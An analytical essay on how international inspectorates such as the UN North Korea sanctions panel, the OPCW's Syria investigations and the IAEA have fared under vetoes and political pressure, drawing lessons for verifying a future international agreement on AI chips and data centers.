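Russia argued that the sanctions had failed, heavily burdened ordinary North Koreans and, unlike other UN sanctions, had no end date. It also accused the panel of analyzing newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. China, which abstained, supported a yearly review and said sanctions should serve a political settlement and not last indefinitely. These complaints have some merit. North Korea had carried out more than 100 ballistic missile tests since January 2021 despite the sanctions, and Furukawa himself had criticized the panel's sourcing.

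But doubts about sanctions are a weak reason to stop collecting information on them. Malta's representative said the Council should keep any debate about the sanctions separate from the panel's renewal, according to the UN's account of the meeting. Lopez also said the panel's work had led to new humanitarian exemptions, so it had helped with the issue that Russia and China emphasized.

Critics thought Russia had used its veto to protect itself. It was buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, in breach of the sanctions, and the panel had begun to report on the trade. South Korea's representative compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia replied that Western governments wanted to use the panel to spread unfounded insinuations.

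The timing supports the critics' view. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9292nd meeting* (2023), Russia complained that year about the sanctions' effect on civilians and the panel's working methods, but still voted for renewal. By the next vote, it had much more to lose from the panel's reports. Russia had also vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali in August 2023, after the panel there reported on the Wagner Group, a Russian paramilitary force.

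### The odds of yearly renewal

Suppose a panel faces a 5% risk of a veto at each yearly renewal, and each vote is independent of the others. Its chance of surviving fifteen votes is 0.95 multiplied by itself fifteen times:

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

Even a panel that looks safe in any single year has slightly less than a 50% chance of being renewed in all fifteen annual votes. The North Korea panel was renewed fourteen times before the fifteenth vote failed.

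| Risk of a veto at each vote | Chance of surviving 15 yearly votes | Chance over the same period with a vote every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 95% |
| 5% | 46% | 77% |
| 10% | 21% | 59% |

The 5% figure is only an assumption. Russian vetoes ended the panels on Mali and North Korea, leaving nine panels and similar groups in June 2024. Two of eleven were therefore lost in two years, or nearly 10% a year, though relations among the great powers were unusually bad in those years.

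The votes aren't really independent either. The risk to the North Korea panel was probably very low for years, then rose sharply once Russia started buying North Korean weapons. Permanent members also tolerate panels they dislike. In February 2025 Russia and China abstained on the renewal of the Sudan panel, letting it continue, although Russia criticized the panel's recent work in *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia*. Less frequent votes might help less than the table suggests, because a government would have a stronger reason to veto a panel it had to accept for three years.

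The default outcome when the Council does not act may matter more than how often it votes. The panel had an end date, so a veto of its renewal was enough to end it. The sanctions on North Korea continued because they had no end date, and any resolution to lift them would need the consent of the United States, Britain and France. Russia's proposed expiry date would have allowed a single veto to end the sanctions too.

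Even an AI monitoring body created by the Council could have an open-ended mandate, as UNSCOM did. A single veto would then prevent the Council from closing it. But governments would also find it hard to close a body that had stopped being useful, as they did with UNMOVIC.

### The removal of José Bustani

No government can end the OPCW by voting against its renewal. In 2002 the United States instead campaigned to remove the organization's director-general, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who had led it since 1997. Its members had reappointed him by acclamation in 2000, a year before his first term ended.

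The United States accused José Bustani, the OPCW's Director-General, of arrogance, incompetence and bias and circulated a list of 30 complaints, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *OPWC Searches For New Director-general after Bustani Dismissal* (2002). In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), Bustani said he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had refused one member's demand for copies of every inspection report. He also said his critics blamed him for trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Iraqi membership would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors while Washington was considering war, so his suspicion about the motive was plausible, but it does not prove that he managed the organization well.

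The Americans first brought a motion of no confidence to the Executive Council in March. It got 17 votes in favour and 5 against, with 18 abstentions. Substantive decisions there need two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so the motion failed.

The United States then called a special session of the conference of all members. A decision there required two-thirds of the members "present and voting", which excluded abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002). On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 votes were 87% of those cast for or against, but just under half of the 98 delegations that voted or abstained, so the motion would have failed under the Executive Council's rule.

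Russia and China both voted against the dismissal, but neither had a veto. Under majority rule, no single government can block an inspection or protect a director.

Money probably influenced the vote. The Sun Journal reported that the United States paid 22% of the budget and that its delegation had suggested it might withhold its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani said Washington owed €12 million that year and had already paid half. He asked the delegates whether €6 million was too high a price for the organization's independence. Nobody knows how many of the 48 governments were worried about the budget and how many simply agreed with the American complaints.

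Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW said the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision, and denied that one government was solely responsible for it. It also argued that members had doubts about Bustani's management when they reappointed him, but did so because they had no other candidate. Bustani replied that they had since found a replacement within a few months.

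The ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled for Bustani on 16 July 2003 and set aside his dismissal (*Judgment No. 2232*). It treated the director-general as an international civil servant with the right to appeal, and reasoned that members could not have unlimited discretion to dismiss officials because this would expose the officials to political pressure. It awarded him compensation for lost pay and €50,000 for moral injury, far less than the €1 million he had sought. But the OPCW had appointed Rogelio Pfirter as his successor a year earlier, and Bustani did not return.

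The ruling gives future directors some legal protection, but it came too late to undo the American victory. A senior US official had denied that the US was setting a precedent but hoped the dismissal would "instill a greater sense of responsibility in international organizations", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US diplomatic might irks nations*. Other agency heads could reasonably have taken this remark as a warning.

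Still, the United States had to persuade 47 other governments to remove Bustani, and the OPCW kept its inspectors and treaty rights after he left. Russia needed only its own vote to close the North Korea panel.

### Large donors and borrowed inspectors

Bustani's dismissal supports the broader charge that agency leaders learn to please the governments that pay the most. Critics often cite as evidence a leaked 2009 cable in which US diplomats wrote that Yukiya Amano, who was about to take over the IAEA, was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision. The cable shows what the diplomats expected of Amano, but it doesn't show that he changed any finding.

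Iran made a similar charge against Amano's successor, Rafael Grossi, saying his May 2025 report had given Israel a pretext to attack. Grossi replied that the decision to attack was political and that his agency had found no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon.

Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA before Amano, is the best counterexample. In 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, he publicly contradicted American claims about the country's nuclear program. The United States later opposed his bid for a third term, but few other governments did, and he kept his job. His experience and Bustani's suggest that a large donor can threaten an agency head but needs support from other members to remove one.

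Governments can also influence an inspectorate through the staff and equipment they lend it. UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. With help from intelligence agencies, it also monitored Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. In early 1999, The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover to install its own equipment and eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. American officials said their help was meant to support the inspections. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, denied knowingly letting anyone use the commission for other purposes.

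Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, partly as an excuse to obstruct them, and the reports made the accusation much harder to dismiss. They also weakened support for UNSCOM at the UN, where Russia was already pressing for changes. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, the new inspectors were UN employees, and Hans Blix insisted that intelligence should flow only from governments to his commission.

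An AI inspectorate would have an even bigger problem with staff on loan from governments. An inspector who spied on a missile factory might give their government useful information about missiles, but copying a model's weights would give it the model itself. American and Chinese companies would have good reason to refuse inspectors still on a rival government's payroll.

### Votes with and without a veto

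On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly because Iran had not explained nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution, which passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and two of the Board's 35 members did not vote.

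| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council renews the North Korea panel, 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Nine votes and no veto | Failed |
| OPCW Executive Council motion against Bustani, 2002 | 17 | 5 | 18 | Two-thirds of all members | Failed |
| OPCW conference dismisses Bustani, 2002 | 48 | 7 | 43 | Two-thirds of those voting for or against | Passed |
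| IAEA Board finds Iran in breach, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Majority of those voting for or against | Passed |

Russia and China were on the losing side in both decisions that passed. If permanent members had held a veto in those bodies, Bustani would have stayed and the Board could not have found Iran in breach. The renewal of the North Korea panel failed even though 13 of 15 members supported it, far broader support than either decision had.

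Majority voting does not make the Board's findings impartial, because many of the governments that vote consider their alliances as well as the inspectors' evidence. But Russia and China could not stop the inspectors from reporting or the Board from reaching a conclusion, whereas the veto on the North Korea panel ended the UN's main investigation of sanctions breaches.

The treaty bodies have some penalties of their own. The IAEA can cut off technical help, and the OPCW can suspend a member's rights. But binding sanctions and the use of force still depend on the Security Council, where Russia repeatedly vetoed action over chemical weapons in Syria. When the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Council in September 2026, Russia and China could likewise block any new penalty.

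Governments have found one way around the veto. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, any participant in the deal could report a serious violation by Iran. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore force the sanctions to return by vetoing that resolution, but none could use its veto to block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month.

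The permanent members had agreed to this rule in advance, as part of a deal they all wanted. An AI agreement could include a similar rule, such as one that automatically suspends chip sales to a country found in breach unless the members vote otherwise. Even so, Russia and China did not accept the result in Iran's case, and although they could no longer block the sanctions, they could still refuse to enforce them.

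## Who used chemical weapons in Syria

Until 2017, a temporary body created by the Security Council identified the users of chemical weapons in Syria. A Russian veto ended its work, and the OPCW's members gave the task to a team inside the OPCW, which has done it since 2019. The two bodies investigated the same war, and in one case attacks only five days apart, so their records are unusually easy to compare.

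Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. By January 2016 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of the entire stockpile Syria had declared. But reports of new attacks, many involving chlorine, had begun in 2014. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that becomes a weapon under the Convention only when someone uses it to cause harm, so destroying the declared stockpile could not prevent attacks with it.

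### Whether, and by whom

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons in Syria. The mission could interview witnesses and collect samples, but it had no mandate to name the attacker. In August 2015 the Security Council adopted resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those responsible.

The JIM had a panel of three leaders and a staff of 23, with offices in New York, The Hague and Damascus, according to a UN fact sheet, *OPCW – UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2018). The UN's regular budget covered only salaries, so the JIM relied on voluntary contributions for its equipment and technical work. It could investigate an attack only if the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons use was at least likely.

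In a little over two years, it named those responsible for six attacks.

| Place | Date of attack | Chemical | Who the JIM held responsible | Date of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government | August 2016 |
| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government | August 2016 |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government | October 2016 |
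| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulfur mustard | Islamic State (ISIL) | August 2016 |
| Umm Hawsh | 15–16 September 2016 | Sulfur mustard | ISIL | October 2017 |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government | October 2017 |

The two findings against ISIL make it harder to argue that the investigators had decided in advance to blame the government for every attack. The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun caused the most controversy, because sarin is a military nerve agent and Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin.

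### The vetoes of October and November 2017

The JIM's mandate was set to expire in mid-November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun was due, the United States asked the Council to renew it. Russia said members should read the report before voting. The United States answered that the investigators' future should not depend on whom they blamed.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
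|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | US draft: renew for a year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Kazakhstan |
| 16 November | US draft: renew for a year | 11 | Russia, Bolivia | China, Egypt |
| 16 November | Rival draft, written by Russia | 4 | 7 members | 4 members |
| 17 November | Japanese draft: extend for 30 days | 12 | Russia, Bolivia | China |

After the investigators blamed the Syrian government in their report, Russia criticized their methods. They had not gone to Khan Shaykhun, which they considered too dangerous, and had used samples that other people collected. Russia's draft would have required them to visit the site and reconsider their findings. Western governments replied that Russia was trying to discredit independent experts to protect an ally.

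Russia's objection about the site visit had merit, since investigators can trust samples more when they collect them themselves. But Russia also vetoed Japan's 30-day extension, which would have kept the staff in place while governments discussed the methods. The JIM closed on 17 November because Russia had vetoed its renewal. A Russian veto also ended the North Korea panel in 2024.

### The June 2018 decision

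The OPCW's members voted in a special session in June 2018 to have the organization's secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, more than the two-thirds required, and Russia could not veto the decision. The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019.

Its first report, OPCW (2020), explains the team's legal basis. Article VIII of the Convention lets the conference of all members decide any matter related to the treaty, and the secretariat must carry out the tasks the conference delegates to it. The Verification Annex already required inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons. The conference limited the team to attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or considered likely and that the JIM had not already attributed.

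Russia and Syria argued that the conference had exceeded its powers, because only the Security Council could assign blame and the members were adding a new power to the treaty without amending it. Their objection has some merit, since "origin" could mean only the place a weapon came from. But it would be hard to trace a bomb to an air force's stores without also casting suspicion on the air force. The team's supporters could also point out that it only establishes facts, and leaves it to courts and the OPCW's members to convict anyone or formally rule that a state has violated the Convention.

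On balance, the supporters had the better legal argument. Still, an AI agreement could avoid a similar dispute by stating from the start whether its monitors may name the company, ministry or government behind a breach.

### An investigation without entry

Syria did not recognize the new team and kept it out of the country for as long as Bashar al-Assad was president. Syria had a clear duty to admit the team, because Security Council resolution 2118, adopted in 2013, had ordered it to give OPCW staff "immediate and unfettered access" to any site or person they considered important. The JIM, a temporary body, had better access than the permanent one. It had kept an office in Damascus and had reviewed the logs of a Syrian airbase.

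The team decided not to treat Syria's refusal as evidence of guilt, which was sensible because Syria objected to the team's existence. Without Syria's cooperation, the team based its first report on help from 16 governments, interviews with 20 people, and videos and satellite images. The UN also gave it access to the JIM's archives.

The team needs "reasonable grounds" to name an attacker, meaning enough reliable information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that the suspect was involved. The International Criminal Court applies a similar test when it issues an arrest warrant, but requires much stronger proof to convict.

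The team started with 39 attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or considered likely. It removed the six that the JIM had attributed, which left 33, and chose nine of those to concentrate on. It favored attacks with many casualties and good existing evidence, so its cases are not a representative sample of all the attacks. It began with three attacks in March 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in an area held by armed opposition groups.

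### The sarin and the bomb

In the first of these attacks, at about 6 a.m. on 24 March, people south of the town heard an impact and soon had trouble breathing. At least 16 went to the hospital. The team had to establish what the chemical was, how it had arrived and who had delivered it.

Laboratories found sarin in a soil sample from the crater and on a metal fragment. Sarin contains impurities that depend on the ingredients and method used to make it, much as the isotopes in North Korea's plutonium depended on its history in the reactor. The team had the results of the JIM's 2017 comparison of sarin from Khan Shaykhun with samples of a key ingredient from Syria's declared stock. The OPCW also knew a good deal about Syria's production methods from its earlier work. The team concluded that the chemical profile of the Ltamenah sarin "strongly correlates" with what the Syrian process would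 produce.

The detailed comparison is in a classified annex that every OPCW member state can read, so Russian government chemists could check it for errors but independent scientists could not. The match was stronger evidence of where the sarin came from than of who used it, since another group might have stolen some. The team looked into claims that opposition groups had staged chemical attacks and found nothing to support them in this case.

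The metal fragment helped connect the sarin to the Syrian air force. It was thick, heavy and cone-shaped, and munitions specialists thought it resembled the nose of two types of Syrian chemical bomb. A forensic institute measured it from photographs and compared it with drawings of both. Its inner wall was the wrong width for one type, so the institute concluded that the fragment probably came from the other, the M4000. Syria said it had converted 2,000 chemical bombs to conventional use before joining the Convention, but the OPCW had never been able to verify this.

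Flight data, including reports from spotters who warned nearby towns about aircraft, showed a Syrian Su-22 leaving Shayrat airbase between 5:30 and 5:45 and attacking Ltamenah. Only Syria flew Su-22s in the area.

The weakest part of the evidence was the chain of custody, the record of who had held each item and when. People in Ltamenah recovered the fragment, but it did not reach the Fact-Finding Mission until February 2018, almost 11 months after the attack. Critics said the OPCW should not rely on evidence that its own inspectors had not collected. The team tried to reconstruct the record by interviewing the people who had handled the fragment and checking where videos from the crater were filmed. It set aside a second fragment because its origin was uncertain and the team could not fully confirm its history.

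That is a reasonable reply, though a video of a fragment in a crater cannot prove that nobody put it there. The finding is convincing mainly because the fragment, the chemistry, the flight data and the patients' symptoms all support it. Someone staging the attack would have needed the right kind of sarin and pieces of the right kind of bomb, and would have had to act while a Syrian jet was attacking the town.

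The evidence was weaker for a chlorine attack on Ltamenah's hospital the next day. The hole in the roof was at least 50 cm wide, large enough for the 38 cm cylinder that witnesses said had fallen through it, but the team could not recover the cylinder. A medical expert said the patients' records alone could not establish with high confidence that chlorine had caused their symptoms. Based on witnesses, images and warnings from the aircraft spotters, the team still found reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian helicopter carried out the attack.

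### A cylinder kept for years

In another chlorine case, a yellow gas cylinder landed near a cave hospital at Kafr Zeita, also in an opposition-held area, on 1 October 2016. The Fact-Finding Mission received the cylinder in April 2017, and the OPCW stored it. The team began its investigation in March 2024, when it could run tests that nobody had done before.

According to the team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), laboratories found a chemical in the cylinder's paint that forms when the paint reacts with chlorine. The concentration was 21 times higher at the neck than on the body, which suggested that the gas had escaped from the top. The brass valve had also lost zinc in a way that matched exposure to chlorine gas.

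An expert simulated the damage to the metal and concluded that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 meters per second. A simple calculation shows why this was important. Without air resistance, an object that starts from rest has to fall

h = v² / 2g = 120² / (2 × 9.81) ≈ 734 meters

to reach that speed. The valley at Kafr Zeita was at most 30 meters deep, and a fall from that height would produce only about 24 meters per second. Nobody could have caused the damage by pushing the cylinder off the edge.

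A second expert ran more than 40,000 simulations that accounted for air resistance and the aircraft's movement. The results left three possibilities: a slow helicopter above 800 meters, a fast one above 550 meters, or a plane flying unusually low and slowly. Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter. The team ruled out the plane and concluded that the helicopter was an Mi-8/17, a Soviet-designed transport model.

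Next it considered 13 airbases within range. Opposition forces held six, and another was too close to the front line. Satellite images showed this type of helicopter at four of the remaining six. Witnesses, including at least five aircraft spotters, pointed to Hama, one of the four.

The evidence that a helicopter dropped the cylinder is stronger than the evidence about which base it came from. In September 2025, Syria's new government gave the team flight records for Hama, which showed no suitable helicopter taking off at the right time. Experts told the team that Syria might well have left a secret chemical mission out of its official records. That is plausible, but it means the lack of a recorded flight could hardly count in the old government's favor. Russia also flew Mi-8/17s in Syria, although the team had no information that a Russian crew was involved.

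The OPCW kept the cylinder, which is a useful precedent for an AI inspectorate. If inspectors stored a suspicious chip or a sealed copy of a data center's power logs, they could examine it again years later with better tools.

### The five reports

The second report attributed a chlorine attack on Saraqib to a helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian army unit. The attack killed no one, but 12 people had symptoms, according to Al-Monitor (2021). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* describes the third report, on Douma, where two chlorine cylinders killed 43 people whom the team could name. The fourth report, OPCW (2024), covered a second attack on Marea, 11 days after the one the JIM had blamed on ISIL.

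| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First, 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24 March 2017 | Syrian air force jet dropped a sarin bomb; at least 16 people affected |
| First, 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 25 March 2017 | Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital; at least 30 affected |
| First, 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force jet dropped a sarin bomb; at least 60 affected |
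| Second, 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces dropped a chlorine cylinder; 12 people had symptoms |
| Third, 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces dropped two chlorine cylinders; 43 named dead |
| Fourth, 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | ISIL fired sulfur mustard shells |
| Fifth, 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force helicopter under the Tiger Forces dropped a chlorine cylinder; 35 named injured |

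The Syrian Network for Human Rights, an advocacy group, likewise counts five reports and six attacks attributed to Assad's forces. Together, the JIM and the team have named those responsible for 12 of the 39 attacks on the team's original list, leaving 27 without an official finding of who was responsible. They have also named those responsible for the attack at Kafr Zeita, which the Fact-Finding Mission confirmed only later.

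The permanent body was slower than the JIM, which attributed six attacks in a little over two years. The team took more than six years to attribute seven. The JIM named the government as responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack less than seven months after it happened, while the team named it as responsible for the Kafr Zeita attack more than nine years afterward.

Part of the delay came from dividing the work between two bodies. The Fact-Finding Mission had the Kafr Zeita cylinder by April 2017 but did not report until January 2022, and the team could not take the case before then. An AI agreement that divides the work this way should set a deadline for the first body or let both start together.

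But the team could work slowly because nobody had to renew it. To publish the Kafr Zeita report in January 2026, the JIM would have needed nine more yearly renewals from the Security Council. The team also had the OPCW's designated laboratories and stored evidence. These advantages helped it keep working from outside Syria but did not get it into the country.

The reports also do not identify the officials who gave the orders, even when they name the government or military unit responsible. In the Ltamenah cases, the team said that attacks of this kind happen only on orders from the highest levels of the armed forces, but it could not establish the chain of command there or in Kafr Zeita.

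### The Douma dispute

The attack on Douma, a suburb of Damascus then held by rebels, led the United States, Britain and France to bomb Syrian targets in April 2018. Syria denied responsibility. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission visited the town and in March 2019 reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

Two months later, an internal engineering assessment by the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson leaked. Henderson had studied the two cylinders and thought someone had more likely placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. If he was right, the government's opponents might have staged the scene.

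The OPCW said that Henderson had not been a member of the Fact-Finding Mission and had not had access to all of its evidence. The mission had used outside experts for its own engineering analysis. Henderson, who had supported the mission's work in Syria and visited the sites, disputed the OPCW's account of his role.

A second dispute concerns how the victims died. Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article strongly critical of the OPCW, says that toxicologists at a June 2018 meeting in Germany ruled out chlorine as the cause of death. The mission's final report left the meeting out of its timeline. Brendan Whelan, another OPCW inspector, asked two colleagues who had attended to join him in raising concerns. According to the article, the OPCW has never rebutted the toxicologists' assessment or explained the omission.

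The Investigation and Identification Team looked at Douma again between January 2021 and December 2022. Another toxicologist reviewed the symptoms for the team and found them broadly consistent with chlorine. The team concluded that a helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The critics object that the team did not identify this toxicologist.

The team's investigation is probably the better guide to what happened, because it took two years and directly examined whether the attack was staged. But the critics are right that the OPCW handled the disagreement poorly. If it had published the dissenting assessments with a detailed answer to each, readers could have judged them. The wider case against Assad's government does not depend on Douma, since the JIM and the team blamed the government for nine other attacks.

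Engineers at an AI inspectorate would also disagree, perhaps over whether the power use in a log came from one large training run or many small jobs. The agreement could give inspectors the right to attach a dissent to any finding, so that governments would not first learn of the disagreement from a leak.

### The suspension of Syria's rights

After the first report, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks. Syria did not. In April 2021 the conference of members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office in the organization. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

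The penalty had little visible effect on Assad's government. That month Syria dismissed the finding on Saraqib as "fabricated" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*), and it continued to keep the team out. Talks between Syria and the OPCW experts checking its stockpile declaration stopped for more than two and a half years. In November 2023 the conference urged governments to prevent transfers of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. At a Security Council meeting that December, a UN official said Syria's declaration still could not be considered accurate and complete (United Nations, *Security Council, in Briefing, Told ‘Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies’ Persist*). Russia said Syria had met all its obligations.

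### What access has shown since Assad fell

Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. Two months later, the OPCW's director-general went to Damascus, and a member of the Investigation and Identification Team entered the country for the first time. Syria's new president promised full access. The team returned in June and September 2025, and on the second trip Syria gave it documents for the first time.

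Assad's government had declared 26 sites related to chemical weapons. By January 2026, the OPCW had information about more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Syria's representative said OPCW staff had visited 23 sites during the previous year. Some of the other sites were in dangerous areas, and mines and damage made the work harder.

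Associated Press (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in May 2026. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the aerial bombs. SANA, Syria's state news agency, said this was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of declared chemical weapons in the country. In early November an OPCW team identified what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons.

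These discoveries show that Assad's government had hidden chemical weapons and that Russia was wrong to say Syria had met its obligations. The OPCW's experts had rightly doubted Syria's declaration for years, but they could not find the weapons until a new government let them look.

The discoveries support the attributions less directly. The Ltamenah findings could be true only if Syria kept sarin and chemical bombs after claiming to have given them up, and the new evidence makes that easier to believe. The Syrian Network for Human Rights goes further, saying a recovered substance links the program to both Ltamenah and Ghouta. But a bomb found in a store in 2026 can show only that the government had the means to carry out an attack in 2017. The new government also wants Assad's officials punished, so investigators need to check the evidence it supplies as carefully as they would have checked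 evidence from Assad's government.

The team has not yet used its access to test one of its older findings at the scene. Security and logistical problems kept it from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished its report. It expected a visit to add little about who was responsible, because nine years had passed and the area was heavily damaged. Access this late is more useful for finding documents and witnesses than for collecting samples.

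The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. Syria now wants a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the special measures against it, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported that an October 2025 Executive Council decision lets the OPCW's evidence, which previously went only to UN bodies, support Syrian investigations of those responsible. Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages on the old program. Those papers may show who gave the orders, which the team could not establish from outside.

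## What can be checked about AI chips and data centers

OPCW investigators could still test soil, metal and paint from Syria years after the chemical attacks. A training run leaves no comparable physical traces, so monitors of an AI agreement would have to rely on the chips, their electricity use and their operators' records. A panel of experts could gather some of this evidence without entering a data center, but collecting the rest would require inspectors or instruments inside.

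### How chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material in powder or liquid form, because each one is a separate object with a serial number. If an operator declares 100,000 chips at a data center, inspectors should find exactly 100,000, apart from any away for repair.

But inspectors learn less from counting chips than from counting uranium. A state must enrich ordinary power reactor fuel much further before it can make a bomb, and inspectors can look for the plant that does this. An AI chip needs no such conversion. The same chip can serve customers and then train a prohibited model, and it looks the same afterwards, with no equivalent of the isotopes that help inspectors work out how nuclear material was used.

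Developers can rent chips remotely, so inspectors could find every chip in its declared place and still not know who had used it. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, but customers can divide their work among several companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a calculation that someone could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each.

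The amount of compute that matters also changes. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is fixed at 8 kg, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so the drafters of an AI agreement would have to keep revising their equivalent threshold.

### What outsiders can see

Production records are the best place to start because so few companies make the parts. TSMC dominates chipmaking, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

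Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these as well, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. A large training run can be done with 10,000. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The facilities Epoch had located held only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

Trade records can help find undeclared data centers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests watching for imports of AI chips that far exceed what a region's declared data centers need. Banks could also flag unusual purchases. A state could try to avoid detection by buying through shell companies, using older chips or making its own. It would still need cooling and electrical equipment, so the companies that supply data centers might notice a customer whose data center has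 not been declared.

Satellites can find large data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who measure size in Nvidia H100s or their equivalent.

| Chips | Power | Cooling | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
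| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-meter shipping container |

In one test, a computer program that classified satellite images recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Because the sample had so few small data centers, the exact limit is uncertain. Intelligence agencies may also do better than researchers with public images.

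Thermal images also show the building's heat, which is hard to hide, although Wasil and colleagues mention putting the data center underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. Heat doesn't prove that a building is training AI, because cryptocurrency mines also give off a lot of heat. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the country, some of which use up to 500 MW.

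Electricity records have similar limits. A data center with 10,000 chips draws about 10 MW day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for monitors to investigate each one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a site with 100 chips. An operator could also build beside a power plant and take electricity directly from it. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training, so accusing anyone on power data alone would be risky.

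Whistleblowers could report things that satellites can't detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. It proposes that companies regularly send employees to an office that the monitors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. A government could still restrict a secret project to a small, loyal group, and that will get easier if AI systems do more of the engineering.

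All of these methods work less well against a government that is trying to hide a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

### What inspectors could do on site

Inspectors could start with methods that need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because several sites can work together on one model and few factories make the chips. Inspectors could also visit during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

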